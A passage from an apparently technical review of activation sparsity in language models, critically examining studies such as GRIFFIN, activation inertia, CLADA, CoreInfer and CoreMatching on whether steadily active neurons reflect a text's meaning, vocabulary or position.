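Using the fixed set of neurons lowers the score of Llama 2 7B by 3.87 points and that of Gemma 7B by 4.38. Choosing neurons based on each prompt recovers 1.47 of those points for Llama (about 38%) and 3.38 for Gemma (about 77%). Gemma's larger recovery is consistent with its sharper streaks.

The fixed set also does well, keeping 86% of the full score in Llama and 84% in Gemma, so most of the models' performance on this task comes from neurons that are useful for news articles in general. Choosing neurons for specific prompts helps less as more prompts share one set, as expected if pooling averages out what is particular to each text.

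The last row of the table best shows what the choice of neurons depends on. The worked example has the same format and task as the real article, but the neurons chosen from it alone did worse than the fixed set in both models. The task alone therefore doesn't determine which neurons are useful; the article also matters. Part of the shortfall may arise because one short example gives a noisier estimate than a whole dataset. The relevant feature of the article could be its subject, or its names and vocabulary, many of which a good summary repeats.

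### Shuffled and random text

In an appendix, Dong and colleagues gave Gemma 7B three inputs: a passage from Wikipedia, the same passage with its tokens in random order, and a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. They plotted heat maps of layer 18 for the first 512 tokens of each. All three maps had vertical streaks, which appeared for the shuffled and random inputs "perhaps even more consistently than in unperturbed sequences".

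This comparison was made by eye and covers one passage in one layer of one model. Still, if some neurons stay strongly active throughout a meaningless text too, then finding this pattern in a meaningful text is no evidence that the neurons represent its meaning.

Random tokens are a stronger control than shuffled text because they have no subject. Shuffling destroys grammar and the meaning of sentences but keeps every word, so a shuffled article on contract law is still recognisably about contract law. A model could activate the same neurons throughout such a text because it represents that subject.

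But the heat maps only compare how steady the active sets are, and it would be more interesting to compare the sets themselves. A model could activate one steady set on a text about contract law, another on a text about birds, and a third on nonsense, with the first two depending entirely on meaning. Testing this would require measuring the overlap between the sets for a passage and its shuffled version, and between the sets for two unrelated random sequences. A high overlap in the first case would suggest that the words matter more than their order. A high overlap in the second would point to a default set that the model activates when it can't interpret the input. Dong and colleagues report neither measurement.

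They infer that something in natural language makes activations more diverse, and leave the cause to future work. The inference is reasonable if the difference between the heat maps also appears in other layers and models. Ordinary text moves between names, quotations, numbers and subordinate clauses, and it makes sense for a model to process these differently. If so, the neurons whose activations change from token to token might reveal more about the content than those that stay strongly active, although GRIFFIN tends to keep the steady ones and discard the others.

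### Activation inertia

Ma and colleagues call the same tendency "activation inertia" and claim that it is unrelated to the meaning of the current token. Their first experiment separates the influence of earlier tokens from that of always-active neurons. They fed a model 16 tokens from the start of an XSum prompt, first each on its own and then together as a sequence. If always-active neurons were the whole explanation, the heat maps of neuron activity would have the same streaks in both cases, but the sequence had more. A larger version gave the same result, though Ma and colleagues concede that the pattern was not very pronounced in either condition. Lists of random words had stronger streaks than sentences, which agrees with the appendix on Gemma. These results suggest that activations within a sequence become more alike partly because the tokens share earlier context.

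Their second experiment tests how much that history matters compared with the content. It uses 13 short test sentences, all variations on "Almost one million people visited the city". Some begin with the characters "### Article:". Some replace a word, so that "almost" becomes "nearly" or "less than", and "city" becomes "restaurant" or "planet". One sentence is an exact repeat, which leaves 12 different ones. Ma and colleagues compared the activation patterns of every pair and present the similarities as a heat map without numbers.

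Sentences that shared the opening "### Article:" closely resembled one another. The version with "less than", which reverses the claim, was more similar to the original than to a copy of it without the opening. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that inertia influences a token's active neurons more than the token's meaning does.

The result shows only that a common opening raises similarity, because the sentence with "less than" differs in meaning equally from the original and from the copy. To show that the opening outweighs the content, one has to compare the original's similarity to two other sentences, one with the opening and the opposite content, and one with the same content and no opening.

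One finding by Ma and colleagues does involve a comparison of this kind. "Almost one million people visited the restaurant" was more similar to "Almost one million aliens visited the planet" than to any other sentence, including the same restaurant sentence with the opening added. But it was also more similar to the aliens sentence than to versions of itself that differ in only one word and also lack the opening, which neither the opening nor the content explains. They had included the aliens sentence to mark the dissimilar end of the scale.

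The high similarities also have a mechanical cause. A token receives information only from the tokens before it, so two sentences that begin with the same words have the same activations up to the first word that differs. The city and restaurant versions with the opening are identical until their last word. If the comparison included all their tokens, high similarity was guaranteed, whatever the neurons represent. Removing the opening, however, changes the context and position of every later word.

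Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they used little data and say that they left out ablation studies for lack of space. Their claim concerns only the meaning of the current token, so it is also narrower than their name for it, "semantic-irrelevant activation inertia", suggests. The active neurons could still be related to the meaning of earlier tokens. If forty words about a court case keep certain neurons active at the forty-first, those neurons could be unrelated to that word but closely related to the subject of the text.

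### Replacing the opening of a long text

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains*, tested the influence of earlier text with far more data. Three of them had also worked on the inertia study. They took 2,000 sequences of natural text from XSum and made 2,000 random ones from the same vocabulary, keeping the usual proportions of nouns, verbs, punctuation and so on. They then paired the sequences. In each pair, they replaced the opening of sequence A with the opening of sequence B to make a hybrid, A′. The replaced part ranged from 512 to 1,024 tokens out of 2,048. In layer 15 of Llama 3 8B they measured how much closer the change had brought A to B:

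$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{sim}(A',B)}{\mathrm{sim}(A,B)}-1 .$$

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at token 2,049, so at least 1,024 unchanged tokens of A lay between the replaced opening and the point of measurement. They chose this token over the one directly after the replaced part because it better tests whether a pattern persists, as they explain in the preprint of the same title.

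Longer replacements brought the hybrid closer to B. The regression coefficient for replacement length was 4.12 in random text and 3.91 in natural text, both highly significant. The opening of a text therefore still affects which neurons are active more than a thousand tokens later, even when the text has no meaning.

However, the experiment lacks a control. Lengthening the opening taken from B also increases B's share of the text, from a quarter to a half. Yang and colleagues conclude that the opening dominates the activation pattern, but the result would be the same if every earlier token had equal influence. Replacing an equally long stretch in the middle of A would separate the two explanations. "Dominates" is also a strong word given that the regression explains 12% to 13% of the variation in $\Delta$.

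Yang and colleagues also interpret the gap between the coefficients, 4.12 and 3.91, as a sign that processing natural language interferes with the pattern. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.19 for each coefficient, which gives a standard error of about 0.27 for the gap. The gap is only 0.21, so there may be no difference.

Their better evidence for such interference comes from two measures of how hard a text is to predict. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Entropy is the average surprisal the model expected before seeing that token. In natural text, higher surprisal went with a smaller shift towards B, with a coefficient of −0.80. In random text, surprisal had no significant effect. Yang and colleagues propose that an unexpected word activates additional neurons and so disrupts the set that earlier text established.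 This fits the suggestion that natural language makes activations more diverse. However, the evidence is a correlation, and surprising tokens also tend to be names, numbers and rare words, which might activate unusual neurons for other reasons.

Some details of the regression make its exact numbers hard to rely on. The results list a coefficient for sequence length, but the table of descriptive statistics in the 2025 preprint gives this length as 2,048 for every sequence. A regression can't separate the effect of a variable that never changes from the constant term. Yang and colleagues also report no significant effect for entropy in random text, although the value they print beside the coefficient, −4.38, would normally indicate a clear one.

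### Adapting the active set to surprise

Yang and colleagues used these findings to design CLADA (Cognitive-Load-Aware Dynamic Activation). Like GRIFFIN, it uses the prompt to decide which neurons to keep, but it measures each neuron's contribution to the layer's output, $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$, which takes into account the vector that GRIFFIN's score leaves out. In each layer, it discards neurons whose contribution is below a threshold $\tau$. The method uses sample texts to find the highest threshold at which the discarded contributions, added together, average at most 20% of the length of the layer's full output.

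During generation, CLADA adjusts the threshold for each token:

$$\tau(t)=\tau\,\bigl[\,1+0.80\cdot\mathbb 1(s_t>\tilde s)+0.12\cdot\mathbb 1(H_t>\tilde H)\,\bigr].$$

Here $s_t$ is surprisal and $H_t$ is entropy, $\tilde s$ and $\tilde H$ are their medians over the text so far, and $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The factors 0.80 and 0.12 are the sizes of the regression coefficients for natural text. Yang and colleagues don't explain why a coefficient that describes a change in similarity should also work as a multiplier for a threshold.

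The formula also seems to work in the wrong direction. It raises the threshold for demanding passages, so the model discards more neurons there. Yang and colleagues describe the adjustment as a way to provide for such passages, which would suggest using more neurons. When surprisal and entropy are both above their medians, a neuron has to contribute 1.92 times as much as usual to be kept.

With about half the neurons removed, CLADA generated text roughly a fifth faster than the full model and lost little accuracy. On XSum, for example, Llama 3 8B scored 29.47 instead of 29.62. The adjustment for surprise doesn't explain these results. TDA, an earlier method from Ma and colleagues, also searches for its thresholds in advance and applies them to the prompt to choose the neurons, but it ignores surprisal and entropy. In the main comparison, which covers six models and nine tests, the two methods'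 scores are identical to two decimal places in 53 of 54 cases.

In a separate ablation, however, Yang and colleagues switched off the adjustment, and scores on four tests fell by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, measured relative to the full model's score. If this effect were general, TDA should have done visibly worse than CLADA. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, and it is still unclear whether adapting the active set to surprise improves a model's output.

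### Where the steadiness could come from

A feed-forward layer has access to earlier tokens only through its input vector, so the cause of flocking has to be something that the input vectors of a text have in common. Write the vector for token $t$ as $x_t=c+e_t$, where $c$ is the average over the text and $e_t$ is what is particular to the token. In a plain layer, neuron $i$ then receives

$$k_i\cdot x_t+b_i=(k_i\cdot c+b_i)+k_i\cdot e_t .$$

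The part in brackets is the same for every token. If it varies more from neuron to neuron than the last term does, mostly the same neurons will rank highest throughout the text.

Suppose both parts are independent and normally distributed across neurons, and the top 20% of neurons count as active. The active sets of two tokens then overlap by about 0.28 if the constant part supplies half of the variance, and by about 0.48 if it supplies four-fifths, compared with 0.11 by chance. A large common component in the input vectors is therefore enough to produce flocking. That component could represent the text's subject, its language, its formatting, or nothing in particular.

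This also suggests why the set of active neurons might change less in nonsense than in prose. Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. In random text, no earlier token is much more relevant than another, so the average would cover many unrelated tokens and hardly change from position 400 to position 401. In ordinary text, a pronoun draws information from the name it refers to and a verb from its subject, so the average changes as the text goes on. One could test this conjecture by measuring how widely attention spreads in each kind of text and whether the spread predicts the overlap.

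Ma and colleagues favour a more specific cause. In many models, a few tokens, called heavy hitters, receive a large part of the attention from all later tokens. If every later token takes its information from the same few tokens, the input vectors will have much in common. Ma and colleagues present this as a proof, but they derive only which tokens attention selects, then assert that those tokens determine the active neurons. They did not test this, for example by blocking attention to the heavy hitters and checking whether the streaks change.

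The best-known heavy hitter is the first token. Most models put a special marker at the beginning of every text, and later tokens often direct a large share of their attention to it, so it is called an "attention sink". Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the cause in Llama 2. The first attention layer moves the first token's vector into a region separate from those of all other tokens, and a single neuron in the first feed-forward layer perfectly distinguishes the first token from the others. In the next block, a very small number of neurons respond to this difference and add huge values, called massive activations, to the first token's vector. The enlarged vector then attracts attention in later layers.

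Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by the length of the vector each one adds to the first token, then set the top-ranked ones to zero. The first token's vector became much shorter, which is direct evidence that these neurons cause the massive activations. The researchers found similar mechanisms in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. When a prompt repeats one word hundreds of times, the first attention layer can't distinguish the repetitions from a first token, so the same neurons enlarge the repetitions' vectors too. Yona and colleagues were explaining why models fail when asked to repeat a word indefinitely, and their experiments don't concern flocking.

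The streaks in the heat maps are feed-forward neurons that stay relatively strong on hundreds of tokens. They are easy to confuse with massive activations, which are values in the residual stream that occur on one or a few tokens. Massive activations could affect flocking only indirectly, through later tokens' attention to the first token.

That route seems unlikely to explain much. An attention sink absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere, and Yona and colleagues cite earlier work in which it contributes almost nothing to the information that later tokens receive. A head that directs most of its attention to the sink mixes in less of the other tokens, which if anything would keep the tokens more distinct. More importantly, every text begins with the same marker. No token comes before it, so its vector is also the same in every text, and anything it added to later tokens would favour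 the same neurons everywhere. It could contribute to always-active neurons, but it can't explain why unrelated Wikipedia passages have different active sets. Nor does it explain the 13 test sentences if each began with the model's usual marker, because then the sentences with and without "### Article:" had the same first token.

An experimenter could settle this by zeroing the neurons that Yona and colleagues identified and measuring whether the active sets of the tokens in a text become less alike. If flocking persisted, its main cause would have to be the information that attention gathers from the rest of the text, which differs between texts, as the active sets do. That information could represent the text's subject, or it could be little more than a running average of the words so far.

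## Core neurons and the meaning of a sentence

The neurons that stay active through a text differ from one text to the next. Wang, Vahidian and colleagues (2024) claim in *CoreInfer* that this is because the texts differ in meaning. They say that the neurons most often active in a text, which they call core neurons, stay the same as long as its meaning does, and that texts with similar meanings share more core neurons than texts with different meanings do. They use only these neurons to generate the model's answer. The same six researchers presented the work at ICML in 2026 as *SparseInfer*, whose abstract repeats both claims and the 10.33-times speed-up reported in 2024. The experiments described below come from the 2024 version.

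### How CoreInfer chooses core neurons

CoreInfer first takes each token separately. Among the neurons with a positive activation, it keeps the strongest fraction $\alpha$, and these are the token's core neurons, $C_\alpha(x_t)$. It then counts for every neuron $n$ how many of the text's $M$ tokens have it among their core neurons:

$$f(n)=\sum_{t=1}^{M}\mathbb 1\bigl(n\in C_\alpha(x_t)\bigr).$$

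The core neurons of the whole text are the fraction $\beta$ of neurons with the highest counts. Wang and colleagues call the whole text a sentence, even if it has hundreds of tokens. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4. They set $\beta$ to 0.2 for question answering and summarisation, and to 0.4 for translation.

The paper's formulas don't quite match this description. They keep every neuron at or above the $\beta$-th percentile, which for $\beta=0.2$ would normally mean the top 80%. The savings the paper reports fit only if the top 20% are kept.

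The table shows the method on a layer with ten neurons and a text of four tokens. On each token, five neurons have a positive activation, so $\alpha=0.4$ selects two of them, shown in bold.

| Neuron | "The" | "court" | "dismissed" | "it" | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **2.0** | **1.8** | 0.5 | **1.1** | 3 |
| 2 | **1.5** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | **2.2** | **1.4** | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | **9.0** | 0 | 1 |
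| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | **0.9** | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With $\beta=0.2$, the core neurons of the text are the two with the highest counts, neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 4 has by far the largest activation in the table, but it is among the strongest on only one token. GRIFFIN scales each token's activations and then sums their squares. It would select neurons 1 and 4, which score 1.21 and 0.99, while neuron 3 scores 0.77. CoreInfer therefore favours neurons that are often among the strongest over neurons that are occasionally very strong. It also ignores negative activations, which can be large in gated layers.

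Few neurons seem to be enough when the prompt is long. On web text, the perplexity of OPT-6.7B rose by only 2% with $\alpha=0.4$ and by 3% with $\beta=0.25$. Most task scores also changed little, but Llama 3.1 8B's score on SQuAD, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a given passage, fell from 54.3 to 49.7.

The sample outputs in the appendix show some errors that such scores can miss. In one German sentence, two people want to discuss an international agreement and Tehran's destabilising measures in the Middle East. The full model translated both parts. With core neurons only, the model wrote about an agreement *on* the destabilising measures and left out Tehran. In another sample, it repeated a clause about the Denver Broncos until the output ended.

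Wang and colleagues measured the 10.33-times speed-up over the standard software on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The card can't hold all of OPT-6.7B, so the standard software had to keep moving weights between the card and the rest of the computer. CoreInfer avoided this because it needed only 7.28 GB. It was 2.7 times as fast as PowerInfer on the same card.

### Adding text to a long text

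Wang and colleagues tested whether core neurons stay the same when the meaning does by adding fluent continuations to texts of various lengths and comparing the core neurons before and after. Adding 8 tokens to a text of 256 changed 3% of the core neurons, and adding 64 changed 6%. In both cases the measured semantic similarity between the original and the extended text was 1, the highest possible value. In layer 25 of OPT-6.7B, the core neurons changed noticeably while the text had fewer than 100 tokens but were nearly the same at 200 and 300. They conclude that core neurons stabilize as the meaning of a text becomes clear.

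However, the extended text contains the original, so most of the count is the same in both. Suppose a neuron is a core neuron for a share $p$ of the first $M$ tokens and a share $q$ of the $m$ tokens that follow. Its share over the whole text is

$$p'=\frac{Mp+mq}{M+m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p'-p=\frac{m}{M+m}\,(q-p).$$

Adding eight tokens to 256 can therefore change a neuron's share by at most 8/264, or about 3 percentage points, whatever those tokens are. Even in the toy example, adding a fifth token whose strongest neurons are 2 and 4 would only tie them with neuron 3.

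One can estimate how much the core set would change if the continuation had nothing to do with the original. Assume that $p$ and $q$ are independent, that both are normally distributed across neurons with the same spread, and that the top 20% of neurons form the core set. The overlap between the old and new core sets would be about 0.97 after 8 added tokens and 0.76 after 64. Wang and colleagues use the same measure, so their results correspond to overlaps of about 0.97 and 0.94. (The estimate is rough. Real counts aren't normally distributed, and shares vary more over 8 tokens than over 256.)

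The 8-token result is roughly what an unrelated continuation would give, so it isn't evidence about the role of meaning. The 64-token result is more informative, because the core set would have changed much more if the continuation had activated a different set of neurons. But this stability could also come from the vocabulary and style that a fluent continuation largely shares with the original, or from neurons that are frequently active in any text. The 2024 version reports no test with an unrelated or shuffled continuation, which would separate these explanations from meaning. Such a control matters because the heat maps of Gemma 7B showed steadily active neurons even for random tokens.

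The settling after 100 tokens has the same weakness. Any running share settles as tokens are added, because each new token changes it less. The tenth token can change a neuron's share by up to 10 percentage points, and the three-hundredth by only a third of a point. Xu and colleagues got nearly the opposite impression with their much stricter rule that a neuron must be active on every token. A better measure than either would find the core neurons of the added tokens alone, compare them with those of the original text, and then repeat the comparison with a continuation from another text.

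The semantic similarity of exactly 1 is also suspicious. Wang and colleagues compared news articles using Sentence-BERT, a family of sentence-embedding models. Many of these models cut off their input after a fixed number of tokens, often 128 or 256. If Wang and colleagues also used one of these models here, a text of 256 tokens would score 1 regardless of what was added after it.

### Topics and vocabulary in news articles

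The comparison of news articles avoids the running-count problem because each article has its own count. Wang and colleagues computed OPT-6.7B's core neurons for individual articles from AG News, a collection sorted into business, sports, world news and science. They plotted the results with t-SNE, which places items with many dimensions on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbours together. Articles on the same topic formed clusters in every layer after the first three, and the clusters became clearer in deeper layers. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern.

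The clusters are good evidence that core neurons contain information about the topic. They don't show how much of the core set depends on the topic, because t-SNE adjusts its scale to the distances around each point. If the overlap were always close to 0.62 for two sports articles and 0.60 for a sports article and a business article, the map could still show separate clusters. Wang and colleagues don't report the average overlap within and between topics.

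Topic and vocabulary vary together in this collection, so neurons that respond only to words like "coach" or "shares" could also produce the clusters.

The lack of clusters in the first three layers doesn't rule this out, even though the words are already present in the first layer. CoreInfer counts tokens, and most tokens in any article are common words and punctuation marks. In the early layers, the vector for "the" still mainly represents the word itself, so the few topical words hardly affect the count. By the later layers, attention has added information from the topical words to the vectors of all the tokens after them, so even "the" may activate different neurons in a sports article. Clusters would then appear in deeper layers whether this information represents the article's meaning or just a mixture of its words.

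Even if core neurons perfectly predicted a sentence's topic, that would not establish what Wang and colleagues claim about its meaning. "The home side won the final" and "The home side lost the final" have the same topic but opposite meanings. If both sentences activate the same core neurons, those neurons represent the topic at best.

### Agreement with human ratings

Human ratings of sentence pairs provide a finer test than four topics. Wang and colleagues computed how much the core neurons of the two sentences in each pair overlapped and compared this with the ratings in STS-B and SICK. They built on *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models* (Wang, Dai and Sui, 2024), which had compared a different internal quantity with the same ratings.

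Wang, Dai and Sui estimated how much each weight matters to the model's output for a given text. If $D(X,w)$ is the output for text $X$ and $w$ is one weight, they approximate the effect of setting that weight to zero by

$$A(X,w)=\bigl|D(X,w)-D(X,0)\bigr|\approx\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial w}\right| .$$

They did this for all the attention and feed-forward weights in a layer. The similarity of two texts is the cosine similarity between their two long lists of values. CoreInfer describes this as a comparison of activated neurons, but the two are related only in part. For the weight $w_{ji}$ that leads from neuron $i$ to entry $j$ of the feed-forward layer's output, the estimate works out as

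$$\left|\,w_{ji}\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial w_{ji}}\right|=\Bigl|\,w_{ji}\sum_t \delta_{t,j}\,a_{t,i}\Bigr| ,$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$ and $\delta_{t,j}$ is how strongly $D$ depends on that entry of the output at token $t$. A neuron that is equally active in two texts can therefore have a large value in one and a small value in the other. The attention weights aren't connected to feed-forward neurons at all.

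The two papers found these correlations with the human ratings:

| Model | What the similarity compares | STS-B | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | Core neurons | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| OPT-13B | Core neurons | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| OPT-30B | Core neurons | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 7B | Core neurons | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Core neurons | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Llama 1 7B | Effects of weights | 0.30 | 0.52 |
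| Llama 2 7B | Effects of weights | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | Effects of weights | 0.43 | 0.52 |

CoreInfer gives the earlier paper's results as 0.66 and 0.51. These values are correct for Llama 2 7B, but the other two models scored far lower on STS-B. The highest values for core neurons also happen to be 0.66 and 0.51, but those come from two different models. Wang, Dai and Sui used 256 pairs from each dataset, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±0.1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a range from 0.30 to 0.66. They suggest that their measure reflects a text's meaning less than the capabilities the text requires, and that the 13B model may represent these capabilities more densely. Denser representation might explain the 13B model's lower score, but not that of Llama 1 7B, which is about the same size as the best model.

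Core neurons gave steadier results on STS-B, with correlations above 0.5 in all five models, whether their layers were plain ReLU or gated. Always-active neurons and the running count can't explain these correlations. Something about the sentences affects both their core neurons and the ratings people give them.

That something could still be vocabulary. Neither paper reports how well the number of shared words predicts the same ratings, or how well a sentence-embedding model does, so it is hard to know whether 0.66 is impressive. A partial correlation would help. Let $c$ stand for the overlap of core neurons, $m$ for the rated similarity in meaning and $w$ for the overlap of words. The correlation between $c$ and $m$ that remains after taking $w$ into account is

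$$r_{cm\cdot w}=\frac{r_{cm}-r_{cw}\,r_{mw}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cw}^2)(1-r_{mw}^2)}} .$$

For OPT-6.7B on STS-B, $r_{cm}=0.56$. If word overlap had a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings and 0.7 with core-neuron overlap, the partial correlation would be about 0.25. If its correlation with core-neuron overlap were 0.9 instead, the partial correlation would be only 0.06, and core neurons would add almost nothing to a count of shared words. These word-overlap correlations are hypothetical, but anyone with the model and the sentence pairs could measure the real ones.

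The lower correlations on SICK are consistent with vocabulary having a large effect. Many of its sentence pairs differ by a small change, such as a negation, that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning substantially. However, SICK could also be harder for other reasons.

Wang, Dai and Sui also compared whole datasets: yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), programming tasks (HumanEval) and multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU). The results resemble those on AG News. In Llama 2 7B, texts from different datasets had similar patterns in the first 12 of the 32 layers and less similar ones after that. In the later layers, the patterns for the two sets of questions were closer to each other than to those for the programming tasks. Again, this could come from content or from form, since program code has its own vocabulary and layout.

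In one experiment, Wang, Dai and Sui went beyond correlation by removing half of a model's weights, using sample texts to decide which ones to keep. When the samples came from BoolQ, Llama 2 7B scored 73.8% on BoolQ and 43.0% on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. When the samples came from SIQA, it scored 71.9% and 46.5%. Pruning with a task's own samples therefore preserved somewhat more of what that task needs. But the older Llama 1 7B scored lower on SIQA after pruning with SIQA samples (34.4%) than with BoolQ samples (39.8%). They attribute this to a general loss of language ability in the model pruned with SIQA samples.

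### Short prompts

When a prompt is short, its core neurons poorly predict which neurons the model will use to generate the answer. Wang, Vahidian and colleagues tested this with zero-shot prompts, which contain the question or the sentence to translate but no worked examples. They then tried using the core neurons of a group of similar texts instead. The table shows the results for OPT-6.7B. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The translation scores use BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation.

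| Zero-shot task | All neurons | Core neurons of the prompt | Core neurons of similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21.2 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 7.88 | 6.22 | 9.12 |
| German to English | 28.7 | 12.2 | 26.3 |
| Romanian to English | 29.0 | 3.36 | 27.8 |

The prompt's own core neurons did much better when the prompt included six worked examples. Scores fell only from 34.9 to 32.8 on TriviaQA, from 30.4 to 27.9 on German translation, and from 30.7 to 29.3 on Romanian translation.

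Part of the failure may occur because a short prompt has too few token-level core neurons to fill the sentence's core set. In OPT-30B, about 3% of neurons are active on a given token. If OPT-6.7B is equally sparse, $\alpha=0.4$ gives each token core neurons that make up 1.2% of the layer. Fifteen tokens then cover at most 18% of the layer, which is less than the 20% that $\beta$ requires, so the rest of the core set consists of neurons with a count of zero. The choice of those neurons would be unrelated to the prompt.

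The translation results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that meaning determines the core neurons. The score fell by 88% when the neurons were chosen from the Romanian sentence, even though its English translation has the same meaning. A likely reason is that a model needs certain neurons to produce English, and a prompt with little English doesn't activate them. The six worked examples supply English text, but they also make the prompt longer, so these results don't separate the effects of language and length.

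*GLASS* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 3,602 short prompts with reference answers longer than 100 tokens, a combination that should be particularly hard for methods like CoreInfer. It compares the next-token probabilities of the sparse and full models, because small differences add up over a long answer and can make scores based on shared words misleading.

CoreInfer's fallback sorts the texts of a training dataset into groups, using topic labels if the dataset has them, as AG News does. It then finds the group a new prompt belongs to and uses the neurons that are most often core neurons in that group. It keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of the neurons in each layer, with the same values as $\beta$, starting from the fourth layer because the first three showed no clusters.

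The fallback recovers nearly all of the loss, but it isn't clear that similarity in meaning is responsible. A group from a translation dataset consists of other translation tasks with the same format and language pair, so its core neurons might work for any sentence in the dataset, whatever its subject. Comparing them with a single fixed set for the whole dataset would test this, but Wang, Vahidian and colleagues don't report that comparison. GRIFFIN's fixed set kept about 85% of the full model's score on news summaries. *SelectInfer* (2026), a later method for running models on small devices, distinguishes neurons specific to a task from neurons specific to the model. That distinction would help show how much of a group's core set depends on the group's content.

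For datasets without topic labels, such as TruthfulQA, Wang, Vahidian and colleagues grouped texts by the model's own activations in layer 25. They used K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the group with the nearest centre. They then read the groups and found that the questions in each tended to be related, with one group about countries and another about history. This suggests that the activations contain some information about content. It can't show that texts with similar meanings activate similar neurons, because the texts were grouped by their activations and nobody checked how many questions with similar meanings had ended up in different groups.

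The printed examples also point to wording as an explanation. Several questions that appear together begin with "What happens if" but have quite different subjects, such as a penny dropped from the Empire State Building and going outdoors with wet hair. The printed texts include the answers, so if the clustered questions were the same ones as in the test, the chosen neurons could partly reflect the correct answers. That might be why TruthfulQA improved from 7.88 to 9.12.

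### Core neurons and images

*CoreMatching* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, ICML 2025) extends the idea of core neurons to models that process images as well as text. Four of its authors had also worked on CoreInfer. Its main model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, turns an image into 576 tokens, which pass through the same layers as the words of a question about the image.

Wang, Ye and colleagues first checked how many neurons the model needs on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing visible in photographs. The model answered 57.8% correctly with all its neurons, 56.3% with 80% of them, 55.8% with 60%, 53.2% with 40% and only 45.1% with 20%. They describe the loss at 40% as merely 3%, although it is 4.6 percentage points, or 8% of the full model's score. In CoreInfer's tests on text, by contrast, 20% of the neurons were usually enough for answering questions.

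CoreMatching also uses core neurons to decide which image tokens to keep. For each token $x$ it counts the core neurons that have a positive activation,

$$\bigl|\,\Gamma(x)\cap C(s)\,\bigr| ,$$

where $\Gamma(x)$ is the set of all neurons with a positive activation on $x$ and $C(s)$ is the core set of the whole input. It keeps the tokens with the highest numbers and drops the others. In one example, the image shows a rabbit and the question asks about the colour of its clothes. Image tokens relevant to the question shared more neurons with the core set than the other tokens did, and different questions about the same image gave different results.

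Unlike CoreInfer, this experiment reports a chance level. The core set contains 40% of the layer's neurons, so if a token activates about 5,000 neurons regardless of the image, about 2,000 of them should be in the core set. Wang, Ye and colleagues mark 2,000 as the value for a random sample. The true baseline is probably higher, because some neurons are active more often than others.

The result is surprising for two reasons. First, every token contributes equally to the count, so one would expect the best matches to be typical tokens, which in many photographs show the background. Second, LLaVA's usual format puts the image before the question. Attention can't pass information backwards, so the image tokens have the same activations whatever the question is, and the question can change the selection only through its own contribution to the count. In the paper's speed test, 34 of the 610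 input tokens are text, including the question. By the formula for added tokens, these can change a neuron's share by at most 5.6 percentage points. That might be enough to change the selection if many neurons are close to the cut-off, but how often this happens can't be judged from a few sample images.

The accuracy of the finished system is better evidence that the selection works. On GQA, a test of questions about the objects in a picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.0% with 576 image tokens and 61.9% with an average of 64. FastV, which chooses tokens by how much attention they receive, scored 57.5% with 144 tokens. CoreMatching reduced the score more on TextVQA, from 58.2% to 54.5%, perhaps because writing often occupies a small part of a photograph. These results show that core neurons can help to find useful image tokens, but not whether the neurons represent what is in the image.

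Wang, Ye and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the selection should work. Tokens that activate many of the same neurons produce feed-forward outputs that point in similar directions, and these tokens influence each other more in the next attention layer. The model's answer depends on the last token of the input, so the image tokens that share the most neurons with the last token should matter most. The researchers then substitute the core neurons of the whole input for the last token's active neurons, arguing that the two are nearly the same once the meaning is stable. CoreInfer's stability experiment can't support this step, because a count over a whole text can stay almost unchanged while the last token activates quite different neurons.

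## Tests with translations and with different tasks

The AG News clusters and the STS-B correlations don't show whether active neurons depend on meaning or on vocabulary. Translation separates the two much better. "The court dismissed the appeal" and "Das Gericht wies die Berufung ab" mean the same thing but have no words in common, so if they activate many of the same neurons, shared words can't be the reason.

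The best baseline is again the overlap between unrelated texts, but here there should be one in each language, such as the English sentence about the court and a German one about baking bread. Neurons that respond to only one of the languages then lower both overlaps similarly, so a higher overlap for the translation has to come from something particular to the sentence and its translation.

That could still be something other than meaning. Names and numbers often survive translation unchanged, related languages share many word pieces, and a long sentence usually stays long, just as a question usually stays a question. Languages with different scripts, such as French and Chinese, share few word pieces, though digits can stay the same. A translation also preserves the meanings of the individual words. "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog" contain the same words, so if neurons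 represented only a mixture of word meanings, the neurons activated by a German translation of the first sentence would match those activated by either English sentence equally well.

### Finding a sentence's translation by its neurons

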